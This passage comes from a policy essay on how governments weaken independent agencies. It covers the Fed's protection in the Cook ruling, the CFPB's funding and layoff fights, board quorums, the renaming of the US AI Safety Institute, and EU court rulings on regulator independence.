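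The majority upheld the Fed only "as currently structured and with its existing enforcement authorities," and added in a footnote that Congress might not be free to give it new regulatory powers loosely connected to monetary policy. The Board's present powers over banks are therefore safe for now, even those that look purely executive. But if Congress transferred consumer protection or merger control to the Fed to shelter that work from the president, the work might not be protected, and the transfer might prompt a new challenge to the whole arrangement.

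According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fed is so far the only exception to the general rule of *Slaughter*. Other officials who want an exception will probably need a founding-era institution to compare themselves with. The Fed's exception depends on five votes. Only Thomas would have held the Fed's protection unconstitutional, but Alito, Barrett and Gorsuch declined to decide, and Barrett's questions suggest that at least her vote is open.

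### What the justices feared from markets

Several justices were open about the economic stakes. Justice Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. Justice Jackson wrote that the mere perception of partisan influence could lead to high inflation or a financial panic. The Court also published *Slaughter* and *Cook* online at the same moment, instead of posting each decision as a justice announced it, as it usually does. The Washington Examiner editorial *Roberts threads the needle on executive power* infers that Roberts wanted to keep investors from spending half an hour knowing that presidents could fire agency heads but not that the Fed was exempt.

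These are predictions, supported by historical episodes and by briefs from former officials. None of the opinions cites how bond yields or the dollar moved after the August 2025 letter. Those movements would have been hard to interpret, because investors knew that a court might block the dismissal. If a successful dismissal would add half a percentage point to long-term interest rates, and investors gave this one a 20% chance of succeeding, rates would rise by only a tenth of a point on the news. A calm market may therefore mean that investors trust the courts to protect the Fed rather than that they think its independence is unimportant.

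### The second attempt

On the day of the ruling, Trump posted that he would "take appropriate action immediately," as Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* reported. In early August 2026, the White House wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her. The letter, signed by deputy chief of staff Dan Scavino, cited the Supreme Court's ruling and gave her three weeks to respond, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). It alleged crimes punishable by up to 30 years in prison, and argued that her conduct was at least grossly negligent and that this alone made her untrustworthy as a governor.

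Cook's lawyers answered on 26 August, calling the mistake "an entirely inadvertent oversight" (Irwin 2026, *Fed governor Lisa Cook*). They said she had begun her application for the Georgia loan by looking up mortgages for a "vacation home" on the lender's website, and had described the property as a second home in other documents. They said the lender also knew that she had lived in Michigan for over 15 years and held a full-time university post there. The lawyers added that, according to press reports, Trump and five members of his cabinet had made similarly doubtful claims about their own homes. When Irwin wrote, it was unclear whether the president would try again to dismiss her and how the courts would react.

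The second letter corrected most of the first attempt's flaws. It gave Cook an account of the charge, a chance to reply and a deadline. If Trump had done this in August 2025, the dismissal would have come about three weeks later, and Cook could not have won on the ground she did. Giving notice is easy for a president who plans ahead. If Trump dismisses her again, the case will depend mainly on whether the allegation meets the substantial threshold.

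Thomas observed that a bank could dismiss a loan officer for conduct like this, and a governor who helps regulate mortgage lenders can hardly claim that honesty on a mortgage application is irrelevant to her job. If Cook lied deliberately, the misconduct is also serious. The White House's fallback argument is that she was at least negligent. Negligence is easier to prove than fraud, but it is less serious and so less likely to show that she is unfit for office. The evidence about the vacation home suggests that Cook did not intend to deceive the lender, because someone who did would have little reason to tell it the truth elsewhere.

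Trump's motive is also in question. Roberts wrote that courts should defer to the president, but need not be more naive than ordinary citizens. Trump called for Cook's resignation within half an hour of the accusation, before anyone had heard her side, and he has long attacked the Fed for cutting interest rates too slowly. The lawyers' point about the cabinet, if accurate, suggests he objects to this kind of mistake only when a governor makes it. A court could still uphold the removal if the misconduct were grave enough, since a president can have a good reason to dismiss someone he dislikes.

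### What a president can still do

After *Cook*, a president who wants a different central bank has to find cause to remove its governors. He controls the Justice Department and, since *Slaughter*, most of the agencies that hold records on people's finances and businesses, and he can use them to look for it. The case against Cook began with mortgage documents that a housing regulator obtained and passed to the attorney general. An investigation can put pressure on a governor even if it never leads to a dismissal, because she has to pay lawyers and answer accusations in public, and might prefer to resign. The substantial threshold protects her from losing the lawsuit, but does little to ease these burdens.

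Appointments are slower and lawful. With seven seats and 14-year terms, one term ends every two years, so a president can count on filling two seats in four years and would need a second term to reach a majority. Resignations speed this up. Cook first joined the Board to complete the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. The Senate has to confirm each choice, but a bare majority is enough. Cook's confirmation in 2022 needed the vice president's vote to break a 50–50 tie. Ioannidou and colleagues found elsewhere that politicians who can't easily overrule a central bank tend to take more interest in whom they appoint to it.

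Removing a governor is tempting because it lets a president gain a majority on the Board sooner than waiting for seats to open. ABC News' *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* (2026) notes that replacing Cook would give Trump's appointees a majority. Her successor could serve until 2038, long after Trump leaves office. These appointees might still disappoint him, because they would have the same 14-year terms and for-cause protection.

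The committee that sets interest rates has twelve voting members, the seven governors and five presidents of regional banks, so a majority of the Board is not enough to control it. Roberts counted the regional banks' role among the features that keep the Fed apart from ordinary politics. But Thomas's list of the powers Congress gave the Board in 1913 includes suspending or removing those banks' officers. A determined majority of governors might therefore be able to pressure the presidents, and the ruling in *Cook* did not address what protects them.

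Congress could also change the terms of the delegation. Because the Court based Cook's right to notice on the Federal Reserve Act and avoided the constitutional claim, an ordinary law could abolish that right, define cause more loosely or let the president dismiss governors at will. It could instead list the permitted causes and make them stricter. Legislation is the most thorough way to weaken the protection but also the most difficult, because a president would need a majority in both houses and probably 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Congress has removed the for-cause clause only once, by mistake, in 1933.

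## Budgets, staff, quorums and reorganization as other ways to disable an agency

Lisa Cook could sue because the president had tried to dismiss her and the law gave her a claim to her seat. A government that wants an agency to do less can often avoid that kind of lawsuit by leaving the agency's statute in force while withholding its money, laying off its staff, leaving seats empty or moving its work elsewhere.

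The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending, has faced several of these methods at once. Since *Seila Law*, the president has been able to dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, its acting director as well. Vought has endorsed eliminating the bureau, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB director nominee Brian Johnson won't endorse eliminating the CFPB* (2026).

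### Money that the director declines to request

The CFPB's director requests the bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, so the bureau does not depend on annual appropriations from Congress. But the money comes only if the director asks for it. On his first full day, Vought wrote to the Fed that the bureau would take nothing for the next quarter because the $711.6 million it held was enough for a more "streamlined" agency, Banking Dive reported. Congress had protected the bureau's funding from future Congresses but left it under the control of one official, whom the president can now replace at any time.

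In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on the CFPB's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labor costs. Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) puts salaries and benefits at about 88% of the bureau's spending over the previous year or so, so a lower cap mainly reduces spending on staff. The cut is also hard to challenge in court, because Congress may reduce the budget of an agency it created.

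The administration's next step, arguing that the Fed had no money to give the bureau, had a weaker legal basis. The law funds the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings." The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, took this to mean profits, and the Fed had made losses since September 2022. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the argument and held that "earnings" meant revenues, according to Mondaq's *District court refuses to modify preliminary injunction against CFPB*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* adds that the bureau had long requested money even when the Fed was operating at a loss.

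It would be strange for Congress to give a regulator a steady source of income that disappears whenever higher interest rates push the central bank into loss, even though "earnings" can mean profits in ordinary business usage. In a 30 December ruling quoted in Bisaha (2025), Jackson accused the administration of "unabashedly" trying again to close the bureau by another route. The bureau received $145 million from the Fed in January 2026, according to Law360's *National Treasury Employees Union, et al v. Russell Vought, et al*. Jackson could act before the money ran out because she had already issued an injunction in a lawsuit over the bureau's staff. An agency without a pending case might have closed before anyone got a ruling.

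### Two layoff plans

The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the bureau's workers, filed that lawsuit on 9 February 2025. In the same week, the bureau's leaders told staff to stop work, dismissed all 182 probationary and fixed-term employees, and moved to cancel almost all of its 525 contracts. Jackson blocked most of this on 28 March. On 11 April an appeals court narrowed her order to allow layoffs if the bureau first made a "particularized assessment" that it didn't need the employees for work the law requires.

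Six days later, the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 people. Its chief legal officer and two other lawyers had concluded that 207 employees could do everything the law required. The supervision division, which examines banks and lenders, would have shrunk from 453 people to 50. Jackson suspended the notices the next day, and the appeals court soon restored her ban on layoffs.

| Date | CFPB employees |
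|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 1,750 |
| April 2025 | 1,623 |
| First layoff plan, April 2025 | 207 |
| March 2026 | 1,174 |
| Second layoff plan, March 2026 | 556 |
| July 2026 | about 1,100 |

The government argued that Jackson had no authority to hear the case, and in August 2025 an appeals panel agreed, 2 to 1. Michigan Public's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* (2025) reports that the panel held that claims about lost jobs belong in the civil service's review system. The main tribunal in that system, the Merit Systems Protection Board, had too few members to decide appeals at the time. Even with enough members, it could only have given individual employees their jobs back, while the union wanted to keep the agency running. The full appeals court threw out the panel's decision in December and reheard the case in February 2026.

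The bureau then adopted a milder plan. In a motion filed in March, the CFPB (2026) told the court that its leadership did not intend to close the agency. *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, by deputy director Gradler (2026), would have cut 618 jobs under the director's statutory power to "fix the number" of employees. Gradler said that without cuts it would be "mathematically impossible" to comply with the law, according to Banking Dive. Yet in July the bureau's chief financial officer told Jackson that it could afford its current staff indefinitely, which he credited to savings and natural attrition, Banking Dive reported. The staff had shrunk by only about 70 people since the plan, so the budget had probably never required cuts as large as those Gradler proposed.

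In June the full appeals court sent the second plan to Jackson and left her injunction in force. Both sides then asked her to wait for a new director, and she paused the case until after the Senate confirms one, or until early January 2027 if it does not. The Senate Banking Committee approved Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, on a party-line vote on 17 September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). Johnson had told the committee that he did not intend to eliminate the bureau, which he called "a creature of statute."

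The injunction stopped the mass layoffs, but the bureau has still lost more than a third of its staff. Between January 2025 and January 2026, 575 people left by choice or reached the end of their terms. Employees whose jobs the bureau has tried to abolish have good reason to look for others, and no court can order them to stay. In June 2026 Vought told staff outside Washington to move to the new headquarters or lose their jobs. Senators pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that the building has room for only about 550 people. The second plan would keep almost exactly that number. The bureau has put off the move until it has a confirmed director.

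### The work that came back

An agency can also keep its staff but do much less work. In one two-week pay period in February 2025, CFPB employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees on leave for the whole period. The inspector general's review makes it possible to compare what happened to different kinds of work afterwards.

The bureau carried out 200 examinations of financial companies in 2024. It paused 274 examinations in February 2025, and by January 2026 its leaders had let staff resume 14. They planned 64 examinations for 2026. The enforcement division paused 80 investigations, and over the following year the bureau dropped 18 lawsuits and opened two new investigations.

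The complaint service recovered much faster. The bureau tried to cancel the contract for its call center on 11 February but reversed itself the next day. In early March, staff resumed handling complaints, teaching financial literacy and doing research after the chief legal officer told them to do the work "required by law." In June 2026 the service received about 897,000 complaints, up from about 535,000 in January 2025, although a computer system forwards most of them to companies automatically.

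The wording of the statute explains much of this difference. Congress required the bureau to have a complaint unit with a telephone number, a website and a database. It also made supervision and enforcement part of the bureau's job, but set no minimum number of examinations or investigations. A judge can easily tell whether a call center is open, but has no obvious basis for ruling that 64 examinations are too few. Detailed duties are therefore harder to abandon, which supports Moe's argument for writing them into statutes. They also have the disadvantage Moe described, since an agency that must do 200 examinations a year may do them superficially.

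### Setting priorities or closing an agency

The government defends its treatment of the CFPB partly on democratic grounds. Vought testified in July 2026 that he had found the agency "weaponized," according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026). The bureau's report to Congress described most of the lawsuits pending from the previous director's tenure as overreach. Every new administration changes enforcement priorities, and the law lets the director decide how many people to employ. The Justice Department has claimed that courts have no authority over how the executive branch runs an agency, according to American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case*.

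Nonprofit groups and 36 members of Congress replied in court briefs that Vought could not legally shut down an agency Congress had created. Congress has sometimes let presidents reorganize the government by submitting plans that took effect unless Congress objected, but that power last expired in 1984.

Both sides are partly right. A director who moves staff from one kind of case to another is doing the job, and a judge who supervised every such choice would in effect be running the bureau. But a plan to dismiss 87% of the staff after a review by three lawyers, and to cut off their access to work systems the day after the notices, looks much more like an attempt to close the agency. The law gives little guidance on cases between those extremes. The March 2026 plan is a harder case than the earlier one because 556 people could plausibly perform every required function to some degree.

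The Supreme Court faced the same question on a larger scale in July 2025, and twice let the government go ahead for the time being. In *Trump v. AFGE*, unions, nonprofits and local governments challenged an executive order directing agencies across the government to prepare for large layoffs. A judge in San Francisco blocked the order at about 20 departments and agencies, reasoning that a reorganization that large needed Congress's approval. On 8 July the Supreme Court lifted her injunction. It thought the order was probably lawful, but gave no view on the layoff plans agencies were drawing up under it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote that a president cannot restructure agencies in ways that conflict with what Congress has required. Only Justice Jackson dissented.

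This approach is reasonable in principle, since a court can judge a plan better once it has seen it. But opponents then have to sue one agency at a time, often after employees have received their notices. Even if the opponents win, the experienced staff may have taken other jobs by then.

Six days later, in *McMahon v. New York*, the Court dealt with cuts that had already begun. The Department of Education had announced in March that it would shrink from about 4,100 employees to about 2,200, and President Trump then ordered Education Secretary Linda McMahon to prepare to close the department as far as the law allowed. A judge in Boston ordered her to take back almost 1,400 people, finding that the department could not carry out its legal duties without them. The Supreme Court suspended that order without giving reasons. Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, objected that only Congress can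 abolish the department and that a president must not achieve the same result by firing the people who do its work.

In November 2025 the department announced agreements under which four other departments would help run many of its programs. It still exists in law and has a secretary. Neither Supreme Court order was a final judgment, but as in Rebecca Slaughter's case, an interim order gave the president most of what he wanted while the lawsuit continued. The CFPB's employees kept their jobs under a similar injunction that the Supreme Court has not reviewed, so the different outcomes do not necessarily mean the law protects one agency better than the other.

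Congress can intervene if it has something the president needs. The law that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 reversed the layoffs agencies had started during the shutdown and banned new ones until 30 January 2026. The protection lasted less than three months, but it covered the whole government and no one had to win a lawsuit to get it.

### Boards that cannot decide

Leaving seats empty can disable an agency without any action, and it attracts less attention than layoffs. The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs three members to decide a case. When President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, two members remained. Court orders returned her to the board for short periods, but by the end of August only one member was left. The Senate confirmed two more in December, which restored the quorum after almost a year. One of the three members had a term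 ending the following August, so the board would soon need another confirmation to keep its quorum.

Without a quorum, the agency's regional offices still investigated complaints and held union elections, and its administrative judges still heard cases. But a company that lost before one of those judges could postpone the result indefinitely by appealing to the board, which was unable to rule. A missing quorum therefore helps whichever side benefits from delay, which in a case about a dismissed worker is usually the employer.

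The National Labor Relations Board's remaining members can't decide cases without a quorum. For 27 months up to March 2010, the board had only two members, who decided almost 600 cases together. The Supreme Court held in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), by 5 votes to 4, that they had lacked the authority to do so.

The Merit Systems Protection Board has three seats and needs two members for a quorum. It had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, though nobody had dismissed a member. Terms had ended and the Senate had not confirmed replacements. When new members arrived, 3,793 cases were waiting. The board lost its quorum again in 2025, after the president dismissed Cathy Harris and another member retired. It had one member from April to October, while the administration was carrying out some of the largest federal job cuts in decades.

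The timing mattered because these methods reinforce one another. If courts send dismissed employees to a review board that has no quorum, the employees can get an initial decision from an administrative judge but may wait years for a final one. The law sets no enforceable deadline for the president to nominate members or for the Senate to vote on them, so employees can do little in court about the missing quorum.

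### Control over rules and legal positions

An agency with money, staff and a quorum can still lose control of its decisions. Since 1981, ordinary agencies have had to send their major draft rules to the White House for review, but presidents had exempted independent agencies. President Trump ended the exemption on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. Independent agencies must now submit significant rules to an office under the White House budget director. The director can also set performance standards for the agencies' heads and adjust how the agencies spend their appropriations. The order exempts the Fed's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

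Five commissioners may vote unanimously for a rule and still have to wait for the White House before issuing it. Before *Trump v. Slaughter*, commissioners who thought the order imposing this requirement was unlawful could have ignored it and relied on for-cause protection. A commissioner who tries this now can expect to be dismissed. Lewis found that agencies exempt from White House budget review last longer, which gives some idea of how much such exemptions may matter, although the finding measures survival and not independence.

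The same order forbids executive branch employees to advance any interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Such interpretations can threaten an agency's funding, as when the CFPB nearly lost its income because of how one office interpreted the word "earnings." Democratic Party committees sued over this part of the order because they feared the White House would use it to direct the Federal Election Commission. A judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the committees had not shown that the White House had tried to do so or was about to. If a commission quietly adopts the government's view, challengers may never get the evidence they need for such a lawsuit.

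Resistance inside an agency often comes from career staff. Agencies can normally dismiss them only for poor performance or misconduct, and dismissed employees can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. A 1978 law exempts jobs that involve making or advocating policy from these protections. Earlier administrations applied the exemption to political appointees, but in February 2026 the government's personnel office issued a rule extending it to career staff in a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. The office estimated that about 50,000 positions, or 2% of the federal workforce, would move into the category. Unions have challenged the rule in court.

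The administration argues that presidents can't do what voters elected them to do if officials who obstruct their policies are almost impossible to dismiss. Its rule prohibits dismissals based on political loyalty. But employees in the category cannot appeal a dismissal to the board, so the agency that dismissed them would be largely responsible for enforcing the prohibition. As Gehring's point about anticipated sanctions suggests, the rule could change behavior even if nobody loses a job. For example, a lawyer who thinks her agency is dropping a strong case for a bad reason would have to decide whether to put that in writing.

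### A body with no statute

The United States AI Safety Institute had none of these protections. The Commerce Department set it up in late 2023 without an act of Congress, following an executive order by President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The institute researched the risks of advanced AI and tested new models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give it access to theirs. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the institute's director left a few weeks later.

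In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without needing a vote or a court's permission. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's description of the center as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research, and presents the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Testing continued, but the purpose shifted. The center's tasks, as listed by NIST, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The focus areas NIST (2026) presented in March include the adoption of American AI and competition with China. They mention secure deployment but not safety.

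Congress provided about $10 million for the institute in 2024 and the same amount for the center in 2026. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts the center's current budget at $11 million and reports that the administration wants to raise it to $28 million in 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. IFP, a think tank that wants the center to grow, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. These sums are small for the job. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $11 million covers 44 people and $28 million covers 112. Representative Jay Obernolte has said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit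 from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reported.

The body with no legal protection may more than double its budget, while the one with a statute and its own income has lost a third of its staff. This fits Lewis's explanation that agencies survive because the people able to abolish them have little reason to. The administration has a use for a center that evaluates Chinese models and deals with American companies.

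CAISI's usefulness does not make it independent. In a letter of 26 June 2026, the Office of Sen. Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that someone had directed the center to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. If the reports are right, the center could keep its staff, budget and access to the models while the public no longer learned what its tests found. Such an instruction is easy to give, and no law gave the center a right to refuse it.

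Obernolte has sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law. If it passes, only another act of Congress could abolish the center. But the CFPB's experience suggests that a general mandate to evaluate AI models would do little to stop an administration from ordering fewer evaluations or keeping the results private. A court could enforce a specific duty to publish results by a fixed date, although the center's leaders could still choose easier tests.

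## How European Union law protects supervisory authorities

A later Congress could repeal any act that protected an American AI testing center. In the European Union (EU), some national agencies have protections that their own parliaments can't lawfully remove, because they come from a treaty or from legislation that binds all 27 member states. The EU is close to being the outside enforcer that Elster thought societies usually lack.

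EU law overrides conflicting national law. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, applies this rule even to national constitutions. A parliament can still pass a law that conflicts with EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then has to send the government a formal letter, follow it with a final warning called a reasoned opinion, and sue. If the Commission wins, the Court declares that the country has broken EU law, and the government must end the breach. Fines normally require a second lawsuit.

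### Independence from governments as well as companies

A 1995 directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence." In Germany, state governments scrutinized the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data, and could cancel and replace the authorities' decisions. Germany defended this arrangement, arguing that the authorities had to be independent of the companies they supervised and that government scrutiny merely kept them within the law.

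The Court of Justice disagreed in *Commission v Germany* (2010). It accepted that the state governments only meant to uphold the law, but noted that a government may be in business with a company under investigation, want access to databases for tax or police work, or favor a company that matters to the local economy. The Commission did not have to prove that any government had interfered. The "mere risk" of political influence was enough, because an authority that can be overruled may show "prior compliance" by deciding as the government would wish. Roberts relied on the same effect when he protected Lisa Cook.

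Austria's authority had stronger formal protection, since its six members took instructions from nobody, but in *Commission v Austria* (2012) the Court of Justice found that three other arrangements breached the directive. The member who ran the authority's daily business was a federal official whose superior assessed him for promotion. The office staff were officials of the Federal Chancellery, which the authority was supposed to supervise, and the members depended on these staff because the members had other jobs. The chancellor could also demand information about any aspect of the authority's work at any time.

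European judges treat control over staff as a question of independence, which is useful here because much of the weakening of the American agencies since 2025 happened through staff and budgets. The judges were less strict about funding. They allowed Austria to keep the authority's funding inside a ministry's budget, provided that the way Austria supplied staff and equipment did not compromise the authority's decisions.

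### Reorganizing to remove someone

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. Parliament could remove him early only on a few grounds, such as a criminal conviction, and only by a two-thirds vote. None of those grounds applied, but the transitional provisions of Hungary's new constitution ended his term on 31 December 2011. A new authority with the same tasks opened the next day under Attila Péterfalvi, whom the president had appointed for nine years on the prime minister's proposal.

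Hungary defended ending Jóri's term early as part of a change of institutional model, which EU law leaves to each country. It added that Jóri disliked the new model and had said he would not lead it. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice agreed that a government may redesign its authority, but held that it must let the person in office finish the term. Otherwise, every supervisor would work under the threat of being removed through a reorganization. The Court also held that Hungary's new constitution did not justify ending the term early.

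The ruling closed off one of the easiest ways around a rule against dismissal, but it did much less for Jóri. Hungary had argued that it could not comply without dismissing Péterfalvi, which would break the same rule. The Court replied that its only task was to decide whether Hungary had broken the law, and left that question for later. Privacy Laws & Business, in *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, took the judgment to imply that Jóri should get his post back, while the European Commission, in *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities* (2014), left it to Hungary to propose a remedy. By then, Jóri's term had less than six months left. He never returned, and Péterfalvi stayed on.

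The Commission had more success with the rules for the new authority. It objected that they allowed the head to be dismissed in too many ways, and Hungary amended them within four weeks of the final warning. The government probably lost little by giving up a power it had not yet used. It would have lost more by giving up its choice of supervisor, and it fought the Commission on that point to the end.

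Spain raised a similar problem in 2013 when it merged its telecommunications regulator with the authorities for competition, energy, post and several other fields. The telecommunications regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo Almendros, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea Garai, lost their posts less than halfway through six-year terms. Their removal took effect four days before the government adopted the decrees ordering it. According to Pico (2017), other regulators' board members also lost their posts early, but only these two sued.

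Since 2009, an EU telecommunications directive had allowed states to dismiss the head of a regulator only if that person no longer met conditions fixed in advance by national law. Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to apply this rule. In *Ormaetxea Garai* (2016), the Court answered that Spain could merge its regulators before their heads' terms ended, but that the merger alone did not justify cutting those terms short. Spain had to provide rules ensuring that dismissing the heads early did not compromise their independence.

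This is a little weaker than the Hungarian ruling, which required the government to let the supervisor serve the full term. The Spanish ruling seems to let a government end terms early with suitable safeguards, but the Court did not explain what those might be. Letting members finish their terms on the new board would surely qualify. It is less clear whether generous compensation would, since a government willing to pay could still remove a regulator it disliked. The judgment came three years after the dismissals, with about seven months of the original terms left. In 2017 the Spanish government appointed both men to the merged commission.

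### A governor the Court put back

Central bank governors have a stronger remedy. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe to help a private bank. After his release, the office barred him from performing his duties and from leaving the country without permission. Rimšēvičs also sat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area and usually meets in Frankfurt, so the restrictions imposed by one national office also removed a voter from a body shared by all euro countries.

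The Statute of the European System of Central Banks, which is attached to the EU treaties, allows a governor's dismissal only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The governor or the ECB's Governing Council can challenge a dismissal directly in the Court of Justice, without waiting for the Commission to act. Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, and the Governing Council both did so. According to *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (Smits, 2020), nobody had previously obtained a judgment under this clause in the 25 years since it took effect. In July 2018, the Court's vice-president ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name a substitute to sit on the Governing Council until the Court ruled.

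Latvia argued that it had only suspended its central bank governor, and that a ruling would interfere with a criminal investigation. The Court of Justice treated the suspension as a removal from office, since otherwise a government could keep a governor out for years without formally dismissing him. It left the question of guilt to the Latvian courts, but required "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. Latvia provided no such evidence, even after the Court's president asked for supporting documents at the hearing. The Court annulled the suspension on 26 February 2019 (press release, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019).

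The annulment surprised many of those involved. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had recommended only declaring that Latvia was in breach, because EU courts normally leave it to the country to cancel its own measures. Rimšēvičs and the ECB had asked only for such a declaration. According to BloombergQuint's *ECB wins final round in fight over Latvia's curbs on Rimsevics*, Latvia's prosecutor general said the governor could return to work the same day. But he still faced travel restrictions and could not see some of the central bank's documents because he had no security clearance.

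*First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (The Baltic Times, 2023) reported that a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in December 2023 and sentenced him to six years in prison. He denied the charge and could appeal. The Court of Justice's 2019 ruling remains defensible despite the conviction, because the Court had to decide whether a government could suspend a governor without showing any evidence, and a rule that allowed this would have exposed honest governors too. If Latvia had produced its evidence at the time, the suspension might well have stood. A government that plans ahead will find this evidence requirement harder to satisfy than the notice requirement that decided Cook's first case.

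### Slow judgments and modest remedies

| Dispute | First formal step or dismissal | Judgment | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, data protection | July 2005 | March 2010 | 4 years 8 months | Declaration |
| Austria, data protection | July 2005 | October 2012 | 7 years 3 months | Declaration |
| Hungary, data protection | January 2012 | April 2014 | 2 years 3 months | Declaration |
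| Spain, telecommunications | October 2013 | October 2016 | 3 years | Answer to the Spanish court |
| Germany, energy | May 2014 | September 2021 | 7 years 3 months | Declaration |
| Latvia, central bank | February 2018 | February 2019 | 1 year | Suspension annulled |

Member states do not always comply promptly with a judgment against them. Thirteen months after Germany lost the data protection case, the Commission had to write again to demand compliance, as Dissent (2011) reported in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*.

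These delays matter less when the complaint is about a permanent structure, such as Austria's shared staff, because a late ruling still frees the authority from then on. But when a government removes a person, most of the damage occurs while the case is pending. The direct legal consequences for Hungary of replacing Jóri were a declaration two years later and an order to pay legal costs. In the terms of the monetary models, this reversal cost is low and arrives late, so a government that badly wants a different supervisor may accept it.

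The judgments probably do more to deter the next government. Hungary asked the Court of Justice to limit the effects of its ruling because the question was new. The Court refused, saying that the German case had already made the law clear. A dismissed official can also rely on that law in a national court, as the two Spaniards did, without having to persuade the Commission to sue. This works only if the country's judges are willing to rule against the government.

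The central bank remedy is faster partly because the ECB can sue in its own name. The other euro countries also have a direct interest in the outcome, since a government that can intimidate one governor gains influence over interest rates across the euro area. No other body has both a comparable interest in protecting a data protection supervisor and the same right to sue.

### Whether such bodies escape democratic control

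Germany's main objection in 2010 was that the administration must take instructions from a government that answers to parliament. On this view, someone elected should be responsible for data protection authorities because they can order a company to delete data or stop using it. The American argument over accountability in *Trump v. Slaughter* starts from much the same idea.

The Court of Justice agreed that democracy is a founding principle of the EU and that an authority free of all parliamentary influence would be inconceivable. But it pointed out that parliament or the government can appoint the authority's leaders, and that the legislature defines the authority's powers and can require regular reports. Judges can also review its decisions. Germany already had other independent bodies on these terms. This answer is convincing for data protection, because the government is often an interested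 party and a supervisor it could overrule would be of limited use.

EU energy directives from 2009 required an independent regulator to set or approve what companies pay to use electricity and gas networks, or the method for calculating it. German law let the federal government set the conditions by statutory order, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) applied them. Chambers' *ECJ lawyer sees EU infringement of German energy market rules* reports the advocate general's opinion that governments could issue "general policy guidelines" but could not take over the regulator's exclusive task in this way. White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* explains that the Court of Justice ruled against Germany in September 2021 and held that the agency must be independent of the national legislature as well as the government.

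The law firm Becker Büttner Held warned that this could turn the agency into a "super-agency" that writes much of the law it applies, Clean Energy Wire reported in *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*. The complaint is serious because network charges determine how much households and factories pay towards the grid, which in most countries is an ordinary subject of political argument. In 2010 the Court had reassured Germany that its legislature could define an authority's powers, but after 2021 the German parliament could no longer decide in detail how this authority must use them.

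The regulator's remaining democratic link is through the EU. Elected members of the European Parliament and national ministers passed the energy directives, which set objectives the regulator has to follow, and courts can check that it does. A German voter who dislikes the method for setting charges therefore needs the support of other countries to change it. This makes the arrangement hard to undo and any mistake in it hard to correct. Germany rewrote its energy law at the end of 2023, more than nine years after the Commission first objected.

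### Who can change the European rules

A protection in an EU treaty is harder to weaken than one in ordinary EU legislation, because more governments must agree to the change. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, is ordinary legislation. The European Parliament can amend it together with a qualified majority of national governments, usually 15 of the 27 representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Such an amendment could not abolish independent supervision, because the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights require it. Article 130 of the same treaty, which protects central banks, can change only if every member state agrees.

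| Text | Dismissal | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 52 and 53 | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the job | Separate, public annual budget and enough money for the work | The authority chooses its own staff, who take direction only from it |
| Treaty, Article 130 | No rule; the central banks' statute has one | No rule | No rule |
| AI Act, Article 70 | No rule | Adequate funds, but no separate budget | Enough expert staff, but no right to choose them |

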